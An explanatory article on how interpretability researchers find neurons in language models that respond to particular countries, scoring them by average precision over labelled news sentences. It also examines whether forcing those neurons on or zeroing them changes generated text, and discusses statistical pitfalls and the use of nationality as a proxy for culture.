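# Country units in language models: how they are found and whether ablating them changes generated text

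## What would it mean for a unit inside a language model to encode a country?

A country unit is a single quantity inside a language model, usually the activation of one neuron, that tends to be higher when the text concerns a particular country. Researchers find such units by running labelled sentences through a model and comparing its internal values. They then change those values while the model runs and check whether its output changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output from its internal states. If a few thousand units held most of what a model has learned about Ireland, engineers could strengthen or weaken that knowledge without retraining the model. Whether any units work this way is less clear than a phrase like "Ireland neuron" suggests, partly because "encoding Ireland" can mean several things.

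### How a transformer turns text into more text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly random. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, drew each token from the ten most probable ones. Because each chosen token becomes input for all later steps, a small shift in probability can completely change the rest of a paragraph, or have no effect if the same token is picked anyway.

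Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither module replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as follows for layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation steps:

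$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes, attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. After "The capital of Ireland is", the model predicts the next token from the state at the word "is", so attention has to bring information about Ireland to that position before the model can predict "Dublin". After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a function turns the scores into probabilities.

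### What a neuron is

An MLP block expands the incoming vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the list back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. Its input weights determine what activates it, and it adds its output vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

Llama, Gemma and many other current models use a gated version with two sets of input weights. For an incoming vector $x$, the activation is

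$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. (Swish stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and roughly passes large positive ones through. Gemma uses a close relative.) Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, draw out two consequences that matter for country units. The activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. And the output need not match the input: a neuron may respond to Ireland and write Dublin, or respond to a direction in the residual stream and write its opposite. Across 12 models they found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to reinforce what they respond to, while later layers lean towards removing it. Zeroing a late neuron that responds to Ireland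 could therefore make a text more Irish.

Papers also differ in what they count as a neuron. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, count one neuron per gate. By this count, 1% of Meta's Llama-2-7B is about 3,520 neurons, so the model has roughly 350,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, count the outputs of all three MLP matrices, which gives 835,584 for the same model. Zeroing an output of either of the first two matrices silences one gated neuron, but zeroing an output of the third removes one coordinate of the whole block's update, to which every neuron in the block contributes. Zeroing 3,000 neurons therefore does different amounts of damage in different papers.

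### Three senses of "encoding Ireland"

In the weakest sense, a unit encodes a country if it detects the country's name. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, built a small reading test of this ability. In one passage, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and hears back from a company in only one of them, and the question asks where he went. Answering requires only recognising a country's name and carrying it forward. Yamamoto and colleagues call neurons that merely respond to such names "superficial" and try to filter them out.

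A unit might instead help supply facts and customs, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, what people eat at Christmas, or which sports draw crowds. Some of this information is present even when the text doesn't name the country. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed country names from statements about 22 countries and regions, then trained a linear classifier on the internal state of Google's Gemma-2-9B to predict which one each statement was about. Its macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights all countries equally, was 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. They also report that features in early layers mostly track identity words, while those in later layers mostly track richer cultural content.

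In the remaining sense, a unit encodes a country if it affects where a model sets its text when the prompt names no country. A model asked for a story about a wedding has to set it somewhere, and a unit could make it more or less likely to choose Galway. Khanuja and colleagues found a strong default, with 33.1% of responses to such prompts closest to the United States and 26.9% closest to the United Kingdom. They measured closeness by comparing the pattern of internal features that a response evokes with the average pattern for each country, so the figures do not count how many stories name an American or British place.

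Evidence that a unit encodes a country in one sense does not show that it does so in the others. For example, a unit that responds to the word "Ireland" may not store any facts about the country, and one that helps the model recall "Dublin" may be inactive when the model writes the wedding story.

### Why a good detector may have no effect

Even if one neuron's activation separates sentences about Ireland from all others almost perfectly, the neuron might still be irrelevant to what the model writes. (This separation is usually scored by average precision, which the next section explains.) The neuron may respond to something that merely accompanies Irish topics, such as the word "county" before a place name. Or its output vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use, or that another neuron cancels.

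Barez and colleagues accordingly separate information that an observer can decode from a model's internal state from information that the model uses. Decoding produces a hypothesis. To test it, one has to keep the input the same, change the activation and compare the outputs. For a neuron $n$ with actual activation $\bar u$, Yamamoto and colleagues write its causal effect on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

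$$P(y \mid x, n = \bar u) - P(y \mid x, n = 0)$$

which is the probability the answer loses when the neuron goes to zero. Running the model once per neuron would cost far too much, so they estimate the difference from gradients and then check the selected neurons by really zeroing them.

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one because models often carry the same information along several paths. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may have used a component even if removing it leaves performance unchanged. Liu and colleagues found something similar for neurons tied to factual relations such as "company and its chief executive". Zeroing 3,000 of them at a time lowered accuracy on most relations but reduced it to zero on only one.

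### Ways of intervening

All the interventions below act while the model runs and leave its weights alone.

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some reference text. The reason to use the mean is that zero may be an unusual value for the unit. Later layers would then receive a state unlike anything in training, and the output may get worse for that reason rather than because information about Ireland was removed. Dampening, a milder intervention, multiplies the activation by a factor between 0 and 1, so a factor of 0.5 halves the unit's contribution.

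Forcing goes the other way and fixes a unit at the value it typically has when the concept is present, whatever the input. Suau and colleagues take the average over sentences that contain the concept. When they forced 60 units for "bird", out of 414,720, a continuation of "Once upon a time" acquired an invasion of house sparrows. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

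where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Khanuja and colleagues build $v$ from the difference between a country's average feature pattern and that of the other countries.

If forcing an Ireland unit fills a story with Irish places, the unit is enough to push the text that way. The model may still not need the unit to write about Ireland when the unit isn't being forced, and ablation tests whether it does.

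### One neuron, several jobs

Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. When Liu and colleagues zeroed neurons selected for the relation between a star and its constellation, accuracy also fell on questions about which continent a landmark is on, perhaps because both relations involve an abstract notion of location. A neuron selected for Ireland could likewise contribute to text about rain or islands in general, and ablating it would then disturb text unrelated to Ireland.

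The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as an unproved hypothesis, and note a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Neurons remain a natural place to look because the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each one separately, whereas nothing in the residual stream favors individual coordinates over other directions. Other researchers, hoping to find units that each represent one thing, have moved to sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns.

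### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

Much of this research aims to study culture, and uses countries because datasets and surveys already have country labels. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers relied on proxies, measurable stand-ins for some part of it. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, found that 36% of 57 papers used nationality as the proxy, and that 28% of the papers acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

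The label "Ireland" covers both an Irish speaker in Connemara and a Polish family in Dublin, and it is unclear whether it should also cover people in Belfast or Irish Americans in Boston. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) objects that national groupings hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences and overlook diasporas, though it would keep the nation as one layer among many. Labels can also overlap, as in Khanuja and colleagues' list, which has separate entries for England, Scotland and the United Kingdom. A sentence about Edinburgh could reasonably be labelled either "Scotland" or "United Kingdom". *CultureMINE* (2026) cautions that language, region, nationality and demographic group capture different aspects of culture, so one cannot replace another as a proxy.

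Zhou and colleagues argue, more radically, that statements mined from text, of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted", mainly record stereotypes common among the people who wrote the text. If they are right, a unit selected on such statements may track what English-language websites say about the Irish, which a model can represent but which is not Irish culture.

### What the experiments measure

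Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Namazifard and Galke use perplexity to judge the effect of zeroing culture neurons, a test in which the model generates no text.

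Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which a model picks the right option from a fixed list. Yamamoto and colleagues use it for most of their cultural tests, including BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge from 16 countries, where random guessing scores 25%. Liu and colleagues also check for a correct answer, but they have the model generate only two tokens and compare those with the start of the correct answer.

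Free text is open-ended writing, so researchers have to decide what to measure in it. Khanuja and colleagues had two language models score each piece from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the target culture, rarity of the cultural material and fluency. *MAKIEval* (2025) counts the cultural entities that a model names over many generations. One set of 500 English generations about books and the United States contained *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times, a repetition that a single sample would not have revealed.

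These measures can disagree about the same ablation. Suppose that zeroing some units lowers the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" from 0.9 to 0.6. The perplexity of that token rises from 1.11 to 1.67, but the multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as Dublin remains more probable than the other options. A program that always picks the most probable token still writes "Dublin", while one that samples from the model's probabilities writes something else about 40% of the time, up from 10%. An ablation that sharply lowers the model's score on questions about Ireland might also leave the wedding story unchanged, if the story didn't depend on those facts.

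## How are country units found from labelled sentences?

The search for country units grew out of work on ordinary words. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) gave a transformer sentences that do and don't contain a concept, such as "chair" or "football", and looked for individual neurons whose activation alone separates the two groups. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) then applied the method to several dozen countries, including Ireland, in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*.

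The search involves no training and changes no weights. It needs only a model and a few hundred labelled sentences, so the choice of sentences strongly affects which neurons it finds.

### From sentences to a ranking of neurons

The first step is to assemble a concept dataset, which lists pairs $(x_i, b_i)$ for each concept, where $x_i$ is a sentence and $b_i$ is 1 if the sentence contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. These labelled sentences are the method's only definition of the concept, so if the positive sentences for Ireland all came from travel pages, "Ireland" would mean whatever distinguishes those pages from the negative sentences.

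Suau and colleagues used sentences from OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which one word is labelled with its dictionary sense. This gave them 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences, which contain the concept, and 100 to 1,000 negative sentences, which don't. In their 2022 paper, they say they used more negatives than positives because sentences without a concept vary much more than sentences with it. They call the exact numbers arbitrary and leave open how dataset size affects the result.

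Next, the model reads every sentence while a program records the activation of every neuron at every token. Suau and colleagues recorded the outputs of four linear maps in each transformer block, two in the attention module and two in the MLP. In a GPT-2 model of width $D$, these maps have $3D$, $D$, $4D$ and $D$ outputs. GPT2-large has 36 blocks and a width of 1,280, which gives

$$36 \times 9 \times 1{,}280 = 414{,}720$$

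neurons. Only four ninths of them belong to the hidden layer of an MLP. That layer was nevertheless the best place to look: in GPT2-large it had a good detector for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the first attention map, and for more than ten times as many as either of the maps that compress a result back to width $D$.

Each neuron has one activation per token, but the labels belong to whole sentences, so the method keeps each neuron's highest activation in the sentence. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0.1, 0.0, 2.4 and 0.3, its score is 2.4. A neuron that responds once, at the word "Galway", therefore keeps its full score however long the sentence is. But taking the maximum favours neurons that respond to a single telltale word over neurons that respond moderately throughout. Longer sentences also give a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so if the Irish sentences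 are longer than the others, some neurons will seem to detect Ireland partly because of sentence length.

The last step is to score each neuron by average precision. Sort the sentences by the neuron's score, highest first, and go down the list. At each positive sentence, compute the precision, meaning the share of positives among all sentences down to that point. AP is the average of these values:

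$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N^+} \sum_{k\,:\,b_{(k)}=1} \frac{\text{positives among the top } k}{k}$$

Here $N^+$ is the number of positives and $b_{(k)}$ is the label of the sentence at rank $k$. Suppose there are three positives (P) and five negatives (N), and a neuron puts them in the order P P N P N N N N. The positives sit at ranks 1, 2 and 4, where the precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1 + 1 + 3/4}{3} = 0.917$$

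A neuron that ranks every positive sentence above every negative one scores 1. In a large dataset, a neuron unrelated to the concept scores roughly the share of sentences that are positive. With only eight sentences, chance has a larger effect. Random orderings of three positives and five negatives score 0.53 on average, and one in 56 scores 1.

The expert units are the neurons with the highest AP. For the smaller GPT-2 models, the search takes well under a minute per concept on one graphics processor. It often finds neurons that detect a concept very well. In RoBERTa-large, a text-reading model with 221,184 neurons by the same count, the best neuron for nearly every ordinary word sense had an AP above 0.90, and the median word sense had seven neurons at 0.95 or higher.

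### What average precision leaves out

Average precision (AP) depends only on the order of the sentences when ranked by a neuron's activation, not on how much the activations differ. A neuron whose activation is 2.01 on every Irish sentence and 2.00 on every other sentence scores a perfect 1, the same as a neuron whose activation is 10 on Irish sentences and 0 on the rest.

AP also gives high scores only to units that activate more strongly on the target sentences. A neuron whose activation drops sharply on Irish sentences scores low, even though it distinguishes them well. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of how models handle grammar, avoids this by taking the absolute value of each activation. It then compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated uncertainty,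 and keeps the top 1% of units. It uses the activation at the last token instead of the maximum, so a unit's response to an earlier word doesn't count if it has faded by then.

Another option is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the mix of positives and negatives, which makes scores from different datasets easier to compare. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists several neurons with an AUROC of 1.000 for Arabic, and reports that no single neuron controls the output language.

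Another method is to train a separate classifier on all the activations together and rank neurons by how much the classifier relies on them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested rankings on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual model. In about half of them, a classifier that used a random or even a reversed ranking could beat another classifier that used its own best ranking, so accuracy depended more on the classifier than on the neurons selected.

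Antverg and Belinkov also tried a much simpler method, which ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations under different labels. When they changed the top neurons and checked the model's predictions, this ranking found neurons that the model used more than those found by either classifier-based ranking. That is mildly encouraging for AP, which also scores each neuron directly. But they tested attributes such as number and gender, which may behave differently from countries.

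### How the negatives change what a neuron detects

Suau and colleagues built two kinds of concept dataset. For most concepts, the negative sentences don't contain the word, so the negatives for "chair" are random sentences about other things. For 297 concepts, which they call homographs, the negatives contain the same word with a different meaning. For instance, they contrast sentences about a professor's chair with sentences about the kind people sit on.

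A neuron that responds to the word "chair" does very well on tests of ordinary senses but fails on tests of homographs, where every sentence contains the word. Scores were lower for homographs, and in RoBERTa-large the best neurons for them ranged from good to poor. GPT2-large had a neuron scoring above 0.985 for only 10 of the 297 homographs, but it had one above the stricter cutoff of 0.997 for 202 of the 1,344 ordinary senses. Many of the excellent detectors for ordinary senses may therefore respond mostly to the word.

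The equivalent test for countries would compare sentences about Georgia the country with sentences about Georgia the American state. A neuron that still scored well would have to respond to something beyond the name. A similar test for Ireland could compare sentences about the country with sentences that mention it only in passing, such as a list of countries in a shipping notice.

The choice of negative sentences also affects which neurons are selected. For "chair" in the sense of a professorship, Suau and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons selected against random negatives with the top 1% selected against sentences about seats. Both selections used the same kind of positive sentences. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.575, so about a quarter of the neurons in each set were not in the other.

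### Countries as concepts

Faisal and Anastasopoulos collected their sentences from Google News. Each dataset contains news from one country's outlets in one language, and each country those outlets write about is a concept. In USA-eng, the dataset of English-language American news, the positives for India are 100 sentences that mention India. Each country also has 300 negatives. A neuron unrelated to India would get an average precision (AP) of about 0.25 on this data.

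The articles were chosen to be recent so that the models could not have seen them in training, which rules out neurons that respond only to a memorised article. This choice also narrows the concept, because "Ireland" in USA-eng means Ireland as American newsrooms covered it over a particular period. That coverage may be mostly about tax policy and Brexit, with little about food or weddings.

There are 31 datasets, each covering 43 to 69 countries. Twenty-one come from news outlets in different countries. Eight are machine translations of USA-eng, which change the language but keep the content the same. The other two are altered versions of USA-eng, one with names masked and one with incoherent text.

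Faisal and Anastasopoulos used GPT2-medium for English only, and two multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM-560m. All three are very small by current standards. For each country, they kept the 10 or 50 neurons with the highest AP in each layer. Because they selected neurons by layer rather than across the whole model, a layer contributes neurons for Ireland even if none of them detects Ireland well. They don't report AP values for the selected neurons, so readers can't tell how many detect their country well.

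The paper often calls these units "model weights", which is misleading because AP ranks activations. Weights are numbers fixed by training, while activations change from sentence to sentence. This matters for the paper's stronger claim that the geography of countries can be recovered "straight from the weights of the network". The recovered geography also depends on the news sentences, and the same model gives a different map with other sentences.

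### A map of countries drawn from shared neurons

To see whether the models relate countries to one another, Faisal and Anastasopoulos compared the sets of neurons selected for each pair. Their measure is Jaccard similarity, the same overlap that Suau and colleagues had used for words:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the search selects 50 neurons for Ireland and 50 for the United Kingdom, and 20 are in both sets, the union has 80 neurons and the similarity is 20/80, or 0.25.

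With dozens of countries there are thousands of such pairs, so the paper reduces them to a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the countries without loops. For 67 countries, the tree has 66 links. The paper describes the links in terms of similarity but doesn't give the formula for converting similarity to length. It presumably uses something like $1 - J$, since a minimum spanning tree built directly on similarities would join the countries with the least in common.

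They then scored the tree against a real map. For country $i$, let $N_i$ be the countries that are linked to it in the tree and also share a land or sea border with it. The neighbourhood score adds up these correct links over two steps:

$$N_s = \sum_i \Big( |N_i| + \sum_{j \in N_i} |N_j| \Big)$$

Imagine a tree that links Ireland to the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Only the United Kingdom is a real neighbour, so Ireland has one correct link. If the United Kingdom in turn has two correct links, to Ireland and France, then Ireland contributes $1 + 2 = 3$. (The link between Ireland and the United Kingdom counts twice here, once from each end.)

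For USA-eng, Faisal and Anastasopoulos report that in all three models around half of the countries are connected with their real neighbours within two steps. They don't explain how they convert the sum to a percentage, and they give no figure for a random tree. A rough calculation suggests the result is well above chance. If a typical country borders five of the other 66, a random link joins real neighbours about 8% of the time.

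The tree from BLOOM also looks sensible. It groups India, Pakistan and Bangladesh together, and does the same for Latin American countries. Another group contains Australia, New Zealand and Canada, which makes sense culturally but lowers the score because Canada is geographically far from the other two.

The most connected countries are less expected. Sweden, Hungary, Slovakia and Poland are among the top ten in all three models, while the United States, which dominates the news sentences, is in none of the lists. One possible reason is that these models have few neurons specific to Slovakia, so the search returns neurons that respond to central Europe in general, which Slovakia shares with its neighbours. If so, many of the "Slovakia units" are not country units in a useful sense.

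The map is often worse in other languages. Translating USA-eng into French preserves most of the associations, but the score falls to less than half with Russian, Greek or Korean in mGPT or BLOOM. Faisal and Anastasopoulos conclude that geographic knowledge is unevenly shared across languages. The translations keep the news content constant, which supports this conclusion. But machine translation adds errors, and models tend to split names in less common scripts into more tokens, which may weaken the signal in any single neuron even when the model has the same knowledge.

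### Why neighbouring countries might share neurons

Neighbouring countries share more top neurons than distant ones. This has several possible explanations, only some of which involve knowledge of geography.

The simplest reason one neuron can seem to detect two countries is that the same sentences mention both. American news about India, for example, often mentions Pakistan. A sentence about a border dispute between them counts as a positive example for both countries, so a neuron that responds to "Pakistan" will score reasonably well as an India detector.

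Faisal and Anastasopoulos used an automatic tagger to mask names of countries, people and organisations in USA-eng. The score went up, and with mGPT the masked set did better than the original. The paper describes the masking as covering "additional entities" in the positive sentences, which suggests that the concept's own name stays in place. An India sentence, for example, would lose "Pakistan" but keep "India". The higher score is therefore probably not evidence that the neurons don't need the country's name.

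On that reading, the result counts against the explanation from shared mentions, because the map improved after most of those mentions were removed. It doesn't show whether the neurons respond to anything besides the name. The masking also changed only the positives, so a neuron that responds to the mask itself could separate positives from negatives for every country. Such neurons would take up places in the sets without telling countries apart.

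The incoherent dataset is more informative about names. For this dataset, Faisal and Anastasopoulos replaced the original text with random, meaningless text but kept the difference between positives and negatives. The map was almost as good as before with BLOOM but much worse with mGPT.

If a map of countries still appears when the surrounding text is nonsense, the neurons that produce it are probably responding to the names. BLOOM may represent "India" and "Pakistan" as similar words because they occur in similar contexts in its training data, so neurons that respond to one will tend to respond to the other. This is a kind of geographic knowledge, but only in the weakest of the three senses of encoding a country. For mGPT the surrounding text evidently matters, but its neurons could be responding to facts about the country, or just responding to its name less reliably in garbled text.

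### A good map may need bad country units

The datasets also differ in their negatives, which affects how to interpret every comparison between them. In USA-eng, the negatives come from different topics, such as cars and sport. In the 20 other datasets taken directly from news outlets, they are news about other countries.

If the negative sentences are about cars and sport, a neuron can score well as an Ireland detector by responding to foreign affairs, politics or Europe. News about other countries makes for harder negatives, because the neuron then has to respond to something more particular to Ireland to score well. The English datasets with these harder negatives, from British, Australian, Ethiopian and Tanzanian outlets, all produced much poorer maps than USA-eng. Faisal and Anastasopoulos infer that a larger contrast between positives and negatives helps to identify expert units precisely.

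A good map may not be a sign of good country units, because the map's score rises when neighbouring countries share neurons. A neuron that responds to South Asia as a whole raises the score, since it will be among the top neurons for India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. If the negatives for India include news about Pakistan, the South Asia neuron responds to many of those too, so its AP falls and a neuron more specific to India may take its place. The links between neighbours then weaken, and the score drops because the search has become more selective.

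Harder negatives are therefore better for changing what a model writes about Ireland without changing what it writes about Britain, even though they give the worse map. It's unclear from the data how much of the drop comes from the harder negatives, because the datasets also differ in how many sentences the researchers had to repeat and in news coverage, since outlets in smaller countries write mostly about their own region.

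### Choosing the best of 221,184 neurons on 400 sentences

Faisal and Anastasopoulos repeated sentences to fill the set when an outlet had published fewer than 100 distinct sentences about a country. They also replaced some long positive examples with shorter ones after finding that mGPT and BLOOM discarded them during processing.

Repeating a sentence adds no new information, but the AP calculation counts each copy as a separate success. This matters more when the search compares more neurons. Suau and colleagues count 221,184 in GPT2-medium, and the search selects those that score highest on these 400 sentences. Some would score highest by chance even if no neuron had anything to do with Ireland.

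This effect is easiest to calculate for AUROC. With 100 positives and 300 negatives, the AUROC of a meaningless neuron averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. The best of 221,184 independent meaningless neurons would reach roughly 0.65. So luck is not a plausible explanation for a neuron that separates 400 distinct sentences almost perfectly. But if the 100 positives were only 10 distinct sentences about Ireland, each repeated ten times, the best meaningless neuron would reach about 0.87 and look like a decent detector.

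Real neurons are not independent, which somewhat lowers the highest score expected by chance. But taking 50 neurons from every layer includes many that score far below the best.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a broader warning about searches like this. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics showed an apparent response to social situations in a dead fish. In the counterpart for language models, a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A search across many of its internal components found some that correlated with whether a review was favourable. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove such findings. A harder problem is that some results are far better than chance but no better than what the same method finds in a network with random weights.

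Country units may be especially prone to this. A network with random weights still represents "Ireland" by a different vector from every other token. Among 221,184 random neurons, a few will by chance respond more strongly to that vector than to almost anything else, and taking the maximum over tokens picks out that response. A high AP might therefore require no learning, and running the whole search on a randomly initialised GPT2-medium would show how high it can get. The resulting map would also be useful. A random network has not learned that India borders Pakistan, so any tendency to link them would have to come from the sentences.

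Neither Suau and colleagues nor Faisal and Anastasopoulos describe setting sentences aside to check the selected neurons. A simple check would be to select neurons using 300 of the sentences and compute their AP on the remaining 100, keeping all copies of a repeated sentence on the same side of the split. The neurons' scores would probably fall a little, since the original scores are partly due to luck, and the scores of neurons selected by luck alone would fall to around 0.25.

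This split would still not rule out neurons that track a passing news story. If most American articles about Ireland in some month concern one tax ruling, a neuron that responds to corporate tax will pick out Ireland sentences in both halves. Detecting this requires sentences from a different source or period. Faisal and Anastasopoulos already had suitable data, with English-language news from five countries. They compared the quality of the maps from these sources but did not test whether the search finds the same Ireland neurons in American and British news.

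Antverg and Belinkov compared neurons this way for grammar. In one layer of 768 neurons, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French shared 70, whereas two random sets of 100 would share about 13. A similar overlap between Ireland neurons found using newspapers from two different countries would be fairly good evidence that they detect something about Ireland, or at least its name, and not just one newspaper's coverage of it.

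## What happens to the text when country units are forced on or set to zero?

Researchers have selected units by average precision (AP) and forced them on or set them to zero while the model generates text. Forcing a few dozen units on can fill a text with a concept, but setting units to zero often fails to remove the concept. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary words, gendered pronouns and toxic language. The main experiment on forced country units has no unforced text for comparison.

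### Forcing a concept into a story

Suau and colleagues write their intervention as $do(c,k)$, where $c$ is a concept and $k$ is a number of units. It takes the $k$ units with the highest AP for the concept and fixes each one at its average value on the positive sentences:

$$do(c,k):\quad z_m := \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\,:\,b_i=1} z_{m,i}\quad\text{for each of the top } k \text{ units}$$

Here $z_{m,i}$ is unit $m$'s maximum over the tokens of sentence $i$, so the forced value is an average of maxima. Forcing holds the unit near its maximum at every token, which probably produces a stronger signal than any real text about Ireland would.

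The reasoning behind the method starts from a standard identity of probability:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$$

A good text about birds has to be plausible as text, $p(x)$, and recognisably about birds, $p(c \mid x)$. Earlier methods used a separate classifier for the second factor. Suau and colleagues hypothesise that the model already contains such a classifier, made up of its expert units, and uses it when generating text. A text that has mentioned football will probably mention it again, so the model needs some internal record that football has come up. Forcing the expert units on creates that record artificially.

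If this is right, forcing more units should bring in more of the concept until the damage to $p(x)$ becomes visible. This is roughly what happened when GPT2-large continued "Once upon a time" with its "bird" units forced. With no units forced, it wrote about a friend who used to teach high school English. With 40 units, it wrote about treasures and a horse, but no bird. At 60 units it mentioned house sparrows, and at 80 it described ancestors riding about on "chicken-like air wings". At 200 units, or 0.048% of those searched, the text broke down into repetitions of "bird". Each of these is a single sample, so the exact thresholds mean little.

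Forcing seems to work better when the units detect the concept well. For "smoke", "gold" and "retirement", the best unit had an AP above 0.998, and forcing 60 units brought each concept into a news story about unicorns without ruining the grammar. For "work", the best unit had an AP of 0.851. Forcing 40 units produced a story about a palace and a madman's museum with no clear connection to work, and forcing 100 produced little besides the word itself. Suau and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate success and failure, so they don't establish a general relationship, but they are a reason to check a country unit's AP before forcing it.

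Suau and colleagues ran a more quantitative test with pronouns. They gave GPT2-medium about a thousand prompts of the form "The nurse said that" and generated 100 continuations of each prompt at every level of forcing. Making "she" and "he" equally likely required forcing a median of about 15 units for "woman", or about 4 for "man". Prompts that initially favored one pronoun more strongly needed more units. For "woman", the correlation between the initial difference in probability and the number of units needed was −0.81. If country units behave the same way, moving a story to Galway would take more Irish units when the prompt hints at Texas.

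They also checked whether the ranking matters. For two prompts, they forced 30 units at a time, starting with the 30 highest by AP and working down the list, and compared the results with ten random sets of 30 and no forcing. The top 30 raised the probability of the target pronoun the most. The effect tended to shrink further down the list, although it rose again at ranks 121 to 150 for one prompt and 91 to 120 for the other. AP finds units that affect the output when forced, but it ranks some useful units too low. The test measured only the probability of one pronoun, so it doesn't show that the same ranking would find the best units for moving a whole story to another country.

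### Forcing one country while the prompt names another

Faisal and Anastasopoulos applied this method to countries, but they forced on the units for one country while the prompt named another. For instance, they forced on the units for Argentina with the prompt "In Colombia,". They wanted to see whether the generated text would match the units or the prompt.

They used 67 countries in each role. For every pairing they filled five prompt templates, such as "Inside Colombia" and "Colombia is known for", and kept the five continuations of each with the lowest perplexity:

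$$67 \times 67 \times 5 \times 5 = 112{,}225 \text{ sentences}$$

The experiment used BLOOM-560m in eight languages and GPT-2 in English. An automatic tool then linked the people, places and organisations in each generated sentence to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and from there to countries. Few other experiments on country units measure the content of freely generated text.

The generated text often followed neither the country in the prompt nor the country that was forced on. The United States was the most frequent country in the output of both models, at about 11.5% of all the entities the tool found. Each of the 67 countries appeared equally often in the prompts and equally often as the forced concept, so the United States would have had about 1.5% if the text had followed one or the other. Britain, France, India, China, Russia and Japan were also in the top ten for both models.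 In every language, the ten most frequent countries had a larger share of the generated text than of the news sentences used to select the units.

To compare the sources of influence, Faisal and Anastasopoulos took the three most frequent countries in the text for each pairing. They counted how often these three included the prompt's country, the forced country, or any of the ten countries most frequent overall. The top ten scored highest, the prompt's country generally came second, and the forced country usually came last. They report that the forced country had a strong influence in Hindi, but not in Korean, Bengali or Russian.

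The high score for prominent countries is partly built into this measure. Even if the three countries were drawn at random from 67, a group of ten would score ten times as much as a single country. The group also consists of the countries that turned out to be most frequent, so it could hardly score low. Comparing the prompt's country with the forced country is fairer because each is a single country. But if the tool counted the name in the prompt, Colombia automatically got one mention in every sentence that began "In Colombia,". Faisal and Anastasopoulos don't specify whether it did.

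Keeping the lowest-perplexity sentences may also have hidden some of the effect. A continuation that brings Argentina into a sentence about Colombia is less predictable than one that doesn't, so this filter probably favours text that the forcing barely changed. It may also favour well-known countries over obscure ones.

### Nothing unforced to compare with

Faisal and Anastasopoulos don't report what the same models write after the same prompts when no units are forced. They compare the generated text with news sentences, which differ from it in many ways besides the forcing. BLOOM might mention the United States just as often without forcing. The experiment therefore shows that the models still favored prominent countries when country units were forced, but not whether forcing changed the text or by how much.

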